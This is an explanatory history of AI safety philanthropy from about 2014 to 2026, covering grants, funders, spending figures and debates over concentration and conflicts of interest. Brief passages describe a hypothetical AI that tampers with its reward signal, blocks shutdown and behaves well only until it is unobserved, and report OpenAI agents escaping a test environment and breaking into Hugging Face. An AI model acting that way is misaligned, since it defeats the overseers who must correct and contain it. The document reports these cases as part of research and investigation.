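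Open Philanthropy recruited from this circle. Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about tiny probabilities, joined from FHI. Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, became its programme officer for AI risk, and Luke Muehlhauser came from MIRI. Karnofsky, who had once found the community interesting but largely irrelevant to his work, now considered it the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. The movement probably did more for AI safety in these years by supplying staff and persuading one very large funder than through its members' own donations.

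### *Superintelligence* and deep learning

Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but stated more clearly and carefully. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it attracted much favourable attention, some of it from public figures. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving machines objectives that match human values.

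The arguments in Bostrom's book were largely old, so it was probably well received in large part because it presented them clearly and because he held a position at Oxford. Karnofsky also heard that many of the book's points were new to AI researchers, which suggests that they had never considered MIRI's arguments.

The book also came out when AI was visibly improving. Neural networks had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, and DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari video games. Such progress makes a warning about powerful AI easier to take seriously, so it is hard to separate the effect of Bostrom's arguments from the effect of these results.

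The technical details of AI progress mattered to Karnofsky, as did its pace. In 2012 he had expected developers to build AI as a tool that would explain its recommendations and leave people to act on them. DeepMind's Atari player was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward, here the game score. A program trained this way acts for itself from the start, so he came to think developers might find agents easier to build than tools. Deep neural networks are also hard to inspect, which made him less confident that anyone could check an AI's reasoning.

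The new methods gave safety researchers specific problems to work on. Karnofsky described a reinforcement learning system that is no longer confined to a video game. If it learns well enough, it may find that it can get the maximum reward by altering the sensor that reports the reward and then preventing anyone from shutting it down or undoing the change. This would solve the problem as the programmers wrote it, but it isn't what they wanted. The system might also behave well in every test, because it would not discover the trick until it had more ability and more access to the world. Researchers could try to design a system that pursues a real goal in its surroundings instead of the signal that stands for it. A computer scientist could write a grant proposal for that much more easily than for "make a superintelligence friendly".

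### Puerto Rico and Musk's gift

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run charity in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. FLI's founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had given to the Singularity Institute and invested in DeepMind. FLI also published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

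Musk attended the conference and then promised $10 million for a worldwide programme of research grants. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre on existential risk, announced the gift on 15 January and said that most of it would pay for technical research. Musk cited the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

His explanation is the most direct evidence that the researchers' support brought in new money. But Musk can't have needed much persuading, since he already advised CSER and had invested in DeepMind. The letter was also so broad that Karnofsky did not count it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. A researcher who worried only about the reliability of self-driving cars could have signed it.

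In its first round of grants, FLI offered about $6 million for research projects and for new centres on policy and forecasting. It received nearly 300 applications. AI experts reviewed short initial proposals, finalists wrote longer ones, and a panel chose the winners at a meeting in late June. Open Philanthropy had followed the process closely, with Dario Amodei as its technical adviser, and decided that $6 million would leave good proposals without money. It added $1,186,000, which brought the total to about $7 million. On 1 July, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, announced 37 winning teams, about one in eight of the applicants (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*).

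Open Philanthropy's money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's gift required FLI to spend $2 million in each of three years, but some teams wanted money for only one year. If one-year projects took $500,000 of the first year's $2 million, the remaining projects would cost only $1.5 million in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's money had no such condition, and many teams also agreed to spread their budgets over a longer period.

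The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre on AI strategy. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The other 36 grants averaged about $150,000. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received one for work on aligning superintelligent systems with human interests. Others went to Michael Webb of Stanford to study AI's economic effects, and to Heather Roff to study human control of weapons. Four grants, totalling about $449,000, paid for meetings and teaching. One of these went to Anna Salamon, a former research fellow at the Singularity Institute, for a workshop programme for AI researchers.

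### Why it mattered that professors could apply

Much of the money went to university computer scientists who had never been part of the small community around MIRI and FHI. Russell received a grant to study how machines can learn what people value. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received one for work on AI systems that explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received one to study how a system could notice that it was in an unfamiliar situation and behave cautiously. Dietterich was president of the AAAI, a society whose panel six years earlier had mostly judged the long-term dangers to be remote.

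Open Philanthropy considered this the first call for proposals that explicitly aimed to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Until then, a professor interested in the subject could move to one of a few small institutes, or fit the research around other projects. With a grant, the same professor could stay at the university and pay a student to work on it. The award also helped researchers who feared for their reputations, because they could now say that a panel of AI experts had approved their safety project.

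A grant for two or three years also trains students, who can then take jobs elsewhere, so even a project with disappointing results could add to the supply of researchers. Open Philanthropy had offered extra money partly because it worried that a capable researcher who was turned down might give up on AI safety.

The round had flaws that a more experienced funder might have avoided. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible. FLI capped overheads (the share of a grant that a university takes for general costs) at 15 percent, and some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their universities. It also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several wondered whether such small sums justified the long application. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy did not get the chance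 to ask them why. The winners included relatively few projects on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

Open Philanthropy also found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's information had led it to expect. FLI was both asking for money and advising on how much was needed, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, so the round probably added less than $7 million of new research.

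### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that any sufficiently important subject has experts. He reasoned that if leading computer scientists did not support the Singularity Institute, they presumably had strong arguments against it that they had not bothered to state. He guessed that these arguments had something to do with tool AI.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk or afraid of appearing unserious, but often had no concrete reason to dismiss it. In January 2014 he and his colleagues started a brief investigation of the subject for GiveWell Labs, a project that considered causes without proven charities and later became Open Philanthropy. That June, he wrote that researchers were probably neglecting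 the problem "despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". The reception of *Superintelligence* later strengthened a view he had already begun to form.

The book still gave Karnofsky a way to test whether AI researchers had good counterarguments, because its publication was an obvious occasion to offer them. He did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. He also found no unpublished rebuttal in reports from Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

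The test was reasonable but easy to pass, because busy researchers have little reason to write a careful reply to a philosopher. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy ran a better test by asking to speak with 35 AI researchers, looking especially for sceptics. It spoke with 25, about three-quarters of them established academics or senior company researchers, and met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most of the researchers it spoke with seemed broadly supportive but had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent researchers who were probably very sceptical declined to talk.

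By then Karnofsky worried instead that the cause was becoming too popular. Open Philanthropy looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and Musk's gift might have meant that AI risk was no longer neglected. During 2015 Open Philanthropy helped pay for the FLI round and hired Dewey to survey the field. Karnofsky decided there was still far too little work. Musk, the only comparable private donor he knew of, was now concentrating on OpenAI.

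Importance was the strongest part of the case. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but that the stakes were high enough to justify work on preventing one. He also feared misuse by dictators or terrorists.

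His main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable, since work on a distant technology might be futile. The new technical problems partly eased that doubt. He also argued that foundations are good at supporting slow-growing fields, and that a larger community of capable people would be useful even if their first projects were not.

Karnofsky admitted that he might be in an echo chamber. He shared a house with Beckstead, and several of his technical advisers worked on AI safety. He thought that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind. That is hard for anyone to judge about themselves, but his account is unusually candid, and the June 2014 statement shows that his views changed gradually. His opinion also affected spending unusually directly because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few key people a large say in the many judgement calls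 its kind of philanthropy required, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016).

### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite a sceptical review of its research. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for the review. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. An AI with limited computing power would have to make many such guesses. The fifth result concerned systems that reason about computations like their own.

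Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four results that had been written up, and most of these also went to two outside reviewers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The advisers and staff then spent a day discussing it.

The advisers judged most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They thought the results together were about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The paper on self-reasoning was an exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers also doubted that the research would reduce the danger much, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

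MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. This may have been true, but it left donors unable to tell whether MIRI had made progress. Karnofsky had faced the same problem in 2011, when the institute's staff explained why they had few visible achievements.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its smaller grant still equalled about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict because so few people were qualified to give one. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted some researchers to pursue unusual approaches and look for ways in which ordinary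 ones might fail. Its advisers and staff agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. This came to $1.25 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had refused to give a year earlier. By then MIRI had published its work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. Outside reviewers had been unable to read this work in 2016, and MIRI thought it was better than its older work. Open Philanthropy had said it would probably give more if it saw a stronger case for MIRI's research.

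### Berkeley and OpenAI

Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley was a more conventional choice. Unlike MIRI, it had a well-known professor, a leading university and a supply of doctoral students. Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550 over five years, hoping that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for other researchers to learn about the subject.

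The grant to OpenAI was much larger and more controversial. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and in return Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, founded in 2015 to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. But Good Ventures, which had created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, acknowledged in its grant notice that most of OpenAI's work aimed to advance AI research in general.

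Critics could therefore object that money meant for safety would speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, was also concerned that people might take the grant as an endorsement of OpenAI. A commenter could think of nobody who had taken it as a sign that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already knew the field than about someone deciding, a year later, where to put resources for AI safety. That person might see Open Philanthropy's support and assume that OpenAI was a safety project.

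The grant also involved close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Its technical advisers Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could take these ties into account, but they could not tell from the disclosure what Open Philanthropy would have decided without them.

Open Philanthropy answered the main objection in advance, saying it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the research it funded. Karnofsky has since said that the board seat let it help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. This defence is sensible if OpenAI would have gone ahead without the grant, because the grant then added little to the danger and gave Open Philanthropy some influence over how OpenAI handled it. But one director can be outvoted, and the seat lasted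 only a few years. Hoffman's objection also applies whether or not Karnofsky was effective on the board, because outsiders could see the grant but not his work there.

### How much the field spent

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main charities, published estimates of total spending in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

| Year | Estimated spending | Main development |
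|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Nearly all the work takes place at FHI and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | MIRI grows and companies begin safety research |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | FLI's grantees start work and companies hire more |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres open |

The estimates cover organisations that explicitly tried to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If an organisation also worked on other subjects, the estimates include only a share of its budget. They leave out ordinary computer science on topics such as software verification, some of which may have been just as useful. They count money when researchers spent it rather than when a donor promised it, so FLI's 2015 grants first appear in 2016.

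The company figures are rough estimates, based on a cost of $300,000 a year per researcher, including computing and overheads, and on headcounts from informal conversations. DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of them newly hired, while MIRI had seven research fellows. When someone left a nonprofit for a company, measured spending could rise tenfold without adding anyone to the field, so growth in dollars overstates growth in research.

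The 2017 figure was a forecast, and later writers have not always repeated it accurately. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, for example, gives a total of about $9 million, citing the same source. Some of the difference may come from the Center for Applied Rationality, whose 2017 budget was unknown. The estimates included a guess of $1 million for it in some places but not others.

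The forecast also came out a month before the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year for OpenAI was almost as much as the whole field was expected to spend in 2017, but only OpenAI's few safety researchers would have counted towards such a total. Adding up grants labelled "AI risk" therefore gives a much larger figure than adding up the cost of safety research. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, several people who had become rich from cryptocurrency also gave to MIRI in 2017, and Tallinn began to fund a new grants programme through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

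### How other fields got started

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether a funder could deliberately create a field. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for precedents, choosing cases partly for their similarity to AI safety in mid-2016. He found that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals, and that these methods often worked.

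Muehlhauser studied bioethics most thoroughly. New treatments and medical scandals raised ethical questions in the 1960s. American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on them, but theologians and philosophers did, and foundations paid for their first institutes. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of schools did by 1984. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million in early funding had probably played a major part in this change.

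AI safety resembled bioethics in that the established profession had largely neglected the subject. But courts and government commissions gave bioethicists authority over doctors, whereas in 2017 no one could make an AI company adopt a safety researcher's method. This meant safety researchers needed the support of AI developers.

Cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build objects atom by atom) grew very slowly. Their advocates appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. The scientists retaliated, and according to one cryonicist's history, specialists in the biology of freezing changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out. K. Eric Drexler, who had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, founded the field of molecular nanotechnology but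 had little part in the US government's 2003 nanotechnology programme.

MIRI had made some of the same mistakes. It too had reached the public long before it had a technical research programme. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. FLI's grants and the Berkeley centre were a way to avoid such a feud by paying established scientists to take part.

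Funders could draw a more specific lesson about universities from law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse law. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran economics courses for law professors and judges and set up fellowships for economists who wanted law degrees; 16 of the 33 fellows got academic posts. From the early 1980s, the conservative John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at elite law schools, and other schools then felt pressure to keep up. This supports Open Philanthropy's choice of Berkeley, though a fellowship for AI safety would have had to compete with technology companies' salaries.

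The study is suggestive but not conclusive. Muehlhauser examined every case except bioethics fairly quickly, and as MIRI's former director he may have been primed to notice its mistakes in other fields. He also warned that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. If so, being more polite would not have helped them grow, and funding conferences and professorships could not show whether AI safety research would work. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey acknowledged that it was "not a sure thing" that growing the field was the right strategy, but said that field growth at least gave Open Philanthropy something to measure.

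## Who has paid for AI safety research since 2018, and how much?

Charitable funders expect to give about $1.85 billion for AI safety in 2026, more than half of it through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. AI companies also pay for their own safety teams, which probably brings the total above $2 billion, but nobody publishes reliable figures for company spending. Some of the largest donors have owned stakes in AI companies. Coefficient Giving says it is now short of staff to judge proposals rather than money to fund them.

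### Counting the money

The $1.85 billion is the sum of the rows in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a platform on which donors publicly fund projects. It checked grant databases, job advertisements and public statements for each main funder, and made its best guess where it found nothing firmer.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
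|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | – | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
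| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Some money is counted twice because a few of these funders give to each other, though Manifund doubts that this changes the total much. The forecasts are less reliable. A running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled that increase to get about $350 million for the year. The current figure of $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

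The largest figure varies by source. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 comes from the public grants lists, which omit some grants. It also includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which may not all be for AI work. Both sources count money when the funder commits it, so a three-year grant made in 2026 counts in full that year.

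Estimates vary with what counts as AI safety. PierreChuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) counts only "strict AI safety" and puts the 2025 total at $220 million, well under half of Manifund's. A broad definition could include Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others launched in October 2025. The programme covers democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025), and Manifund's total excludes it.

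EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* tries to count spending by every kind of funder, and estimates a total of $700 million to $1.25 billion in 2025. It attributes $400 million to $700 million of this to AI companies, $100 million to $200 million to governments, $50 million to $100 million to universities, and $150 million to $250 million to philanthropists. But Coefficient Giving alone committed more than the philanthropic estimate that year, so the other figures deserve caution too.

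Funding has grown much larger since 2017 on any of these counts. Manifund's total for 2026 is about 130 times the Centre for Effective Altruism's forecast for 2017, which was $10.5 million, or about $14 million at 2026 prices. The comparison is loose, because the 2017 forecast included company researchers and counted money only when it was spent. PierreChuzeville's narrow figure for 2025 is still about 16 times the 2017 forecast. In 2011 the Singularity Institute spent $955,744, including the cost of its conference. That is roughly $1.4 million in today's money, about as much as funders are expected to give every seven hours in 2026.

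Most of the growth in funding is recent. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. *Announcing Trace* reported in August 2026 that Manifund's database had tracked $2.8 billion in grants since 2003, some of it estimated. The sum expected for 2026 is about two-thirds of that total.

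### The main philanthropists

Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and its median AI safety grant up to then was about $257,000. Its grants have since become much larger. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI under control even if it tries to evade the controls, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years.

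Coefficient Giving also decides faster than it did when it reviewed MIRI in 2016. In 2026 it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says it is moving quickly because it thinks AI that transforms society may be only a few years away, and because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them.

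Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019. Part-time recommenders study the applications and advise on who should get the money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about 86 percent of the 2025 grants went to AI. Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI, such as liability laws and off-switches. SFF's total rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026 because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, gave $29 million. Tallinn's part of the main 2026 round, $34.1 million, was about as large as the whole 2025 round.

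Individuals who need a few thousand dollars usually apply elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5-6 million a year until 2024, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Its recorded giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. The smaller Transformative AI Fund replaced it. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, now makes many more small grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,276, nearly all that year, averaging about $7,200.

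A research group can now draw its budget from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the nonprofit's main supporters in 2025 as Coefficient Giving, SFF, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, a research centre and a fund backed by AI companies.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 AI safety briefly had another very large funder, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues opened it that February and planned to give at least $100 million across all its causes in the first year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. This included $5 million for Elicit, a research tool built by the nonprofit Ought, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine of Cornell University to work on alignment theory. The fund was giving to AI safety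 faster than Open Philanthropy did in 2023.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund shut down. Grantees still waiting for promised money did not get it, and many who had received money after 11 August had to return it in the bankruptcy proceedings. The $32 million may therefore overstate what projects kept, although it leaves out grants made after 1 August.

This was worse than just losing a donor, because groups had to return the money. An organisation can usually live on its savings for a while, but one whose savings had come from FTX that autumn could not safely spend them.

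Existing donors filled part of the gap. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, and SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. Grants for reducing existential risk and protecting the long-term future were still 13 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022, according to figures in a discussion of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*. These grants also cover subjects other than AI, so the figure is only indirect evidence about AI safety funding. The replacement money left groups that had tried to find another funder even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tallinn.

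### AI companies and their foundations

Outsiders can only estimate what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated how many safety researchers worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, and assumed that each cost about twice their salary. This gave a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Computing costs probably make the true figure higher.

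EA Crux Project gives $400 million to $700 million for 2025, more than ten times as much. Companies have grown, but how safety research is defined matters at least as much. EA Crux Project counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. This makes a chatbot both less likely to give harmful answers and more useful to customers, so it could reasonably count as safety research or as product development.

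Companies have given much less to outside researchers. In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a $10 million safety fund, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants. The Forum's fund had distributed most of its money by the end of 2025 and appears to be winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power over five years, which it valued at $250 million, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

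The foundations connected to these companies could eventually give far more. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised and gave its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). After the reorganisation, the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" but set no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It promised the first $1 billion within a year.

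AI resilience includes the safety of AI models, defences against biological attacks and the protection of young users. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in such grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. The $250 million in Manifund's table is therefore an estimate, and the recipients are still largely unknown.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in early 2026 that these pledges were worth about $38 billion in total, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. In October the company promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company gave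 AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address. None of this money is reserved for AI safety, and much of it may go to global health or other causes.

### Governments

The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that offers researchers up to £1 million each. The institute awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI. CIFAR, which funded Geoffrey Hinton's neural network programme, also backs the fund.

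In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy. The NSF and DARPA now run AI Forge, which pays universities for research on making AI systems understandable, controllable and reliable. Its second-round awards are about $1.5 million each for one year.

Public funding is still much smaller than private funding, and adding the two would count some money twice. Besides money, government involvement gives researchers the benefit of having grants awarded by panels that do not answer to one rich donor.

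### Do a few funders decide what gets studied?

Coefficient Giving accounted for 72 percent of Manifund's total for 2025. If its staff think little of a research direction, few others can replace the money. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving conceded that it held a "concentrated share" of the funding and that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been funding some of this work in the meantime.

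The donors' preferences matter as well as the staff's. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, turns down some grants that the staff consider excellent, and some conservative policy groups may not suit it. Coefficient Giving therefore tells other donors that it can usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Coefficient Giving is looking for donors, so it has a reason to give a high figure. But if the figure is even roughly right, it supports the critics, because one couple's preferences are leaving some of the best projects without money.

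Coefficient Giving is responding by bringing in more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes. The organization also encourages groups to limit their dependence on any one source. If a group wants Good Ventures to supply no more than half its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures.

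Donors can also let other people choose the grants. Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF followed the advice of its recommenders, and he and Tallinn both support Lightcone Commons, a new fund whose 15 evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky. This involves more people in the decisions, though most of them belong to the same community and may share its blind spots. And in September 2026, SFF's administrators admitted that some applications had not gone forward even though evaluators had recommended them.

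The criticism was largely justified in 2025 but is becoming less so. Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 is 54 percent, even though its own giving has more than doubled.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and the organisation now called Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Critics worry that people who profit from AI will avoid funding anyone who might slow it down. Transformer quotes a commenter who expected such donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

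The bias would not require bad faith. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees read the same things, know the same people, use the same advisers and hold the same shares, so their gifts will tend to go to the same kinds of work. The post accepts that some of them may fund the company's critics. Its claim can be tested against where the gifts go, but most of the money has yet to arrive.

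Some organisations protect themselves by refusing money from AI companies. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes none from AI companies or their executives. The Astralis Foundation does not accept gifts from major AI companies or their employees. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. In March 2026, FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from those companies' staff. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has said, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it and Good Ventures by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so they do not profit from the policies they support.

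People have asked similar questions about the OpenAI Foundation, whose board also controls the company. Orson Aguilar, a nonprofit leader, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman’s desk". A full list of the foundation's safety grants would help answer that question.

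The source of funding matters more when the public has to trust an organisation's judgement than when others can check the work. Other mathematicians can check a theorem about alignment, whoever paid for it. But an organisation that declares a company's model safe is harder to trust if one of its donors owns shares in that company.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called in Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood had been relying largely on a grant from Coefficient Giving. Berger argues that philanthropy should pay for such scrutiny because governments move too slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. The case supports him, but because Coefficient Giving's money still comes overwhelmingly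 from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, it does not show how donors would behave if their wealth depended on the company under investigation.

TNW also warns that a fall in AI shares would cut funding for scrutiny of AI companies when it was most needed. The risk is real for any group that relies on such gifts to hire staff. But if shares fell because AI was progressing more slowly than investors had hoped, safety researchers would have more time.

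### Money, projects or people to judge them?

Luke Muehlhauser was once short of money at the Singularity Institute, but at Coefficient Giving he now has too few grantmakers to direct the money available. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the post stayed empty, that money would usually go unspent for another year. He was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but his organisation said in September that staff time was still its main limit.

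A commenter who has worked as a temporary recommender for SFF was puzzled by this. He could name five organisations, including METR, that could each use another $10 million, and SFF's part-time recommenders found such groups within a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that a good group might have a gap in its budget because it wanted other donors, because the extra work fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because his staff had not had time to look at it again. Only the last reason involves a shortage of people who can evaluate groups. Money can still be scarce for a group that does not want all of it from one donor, because there are too few others.

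Funders also lack good projects to support. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see, such as policy advice in neglected countries. Coefficient Giving's staff now look for people who could start the missing organisations, which takes much longer than assessing an application. In September 2026 it began offering founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

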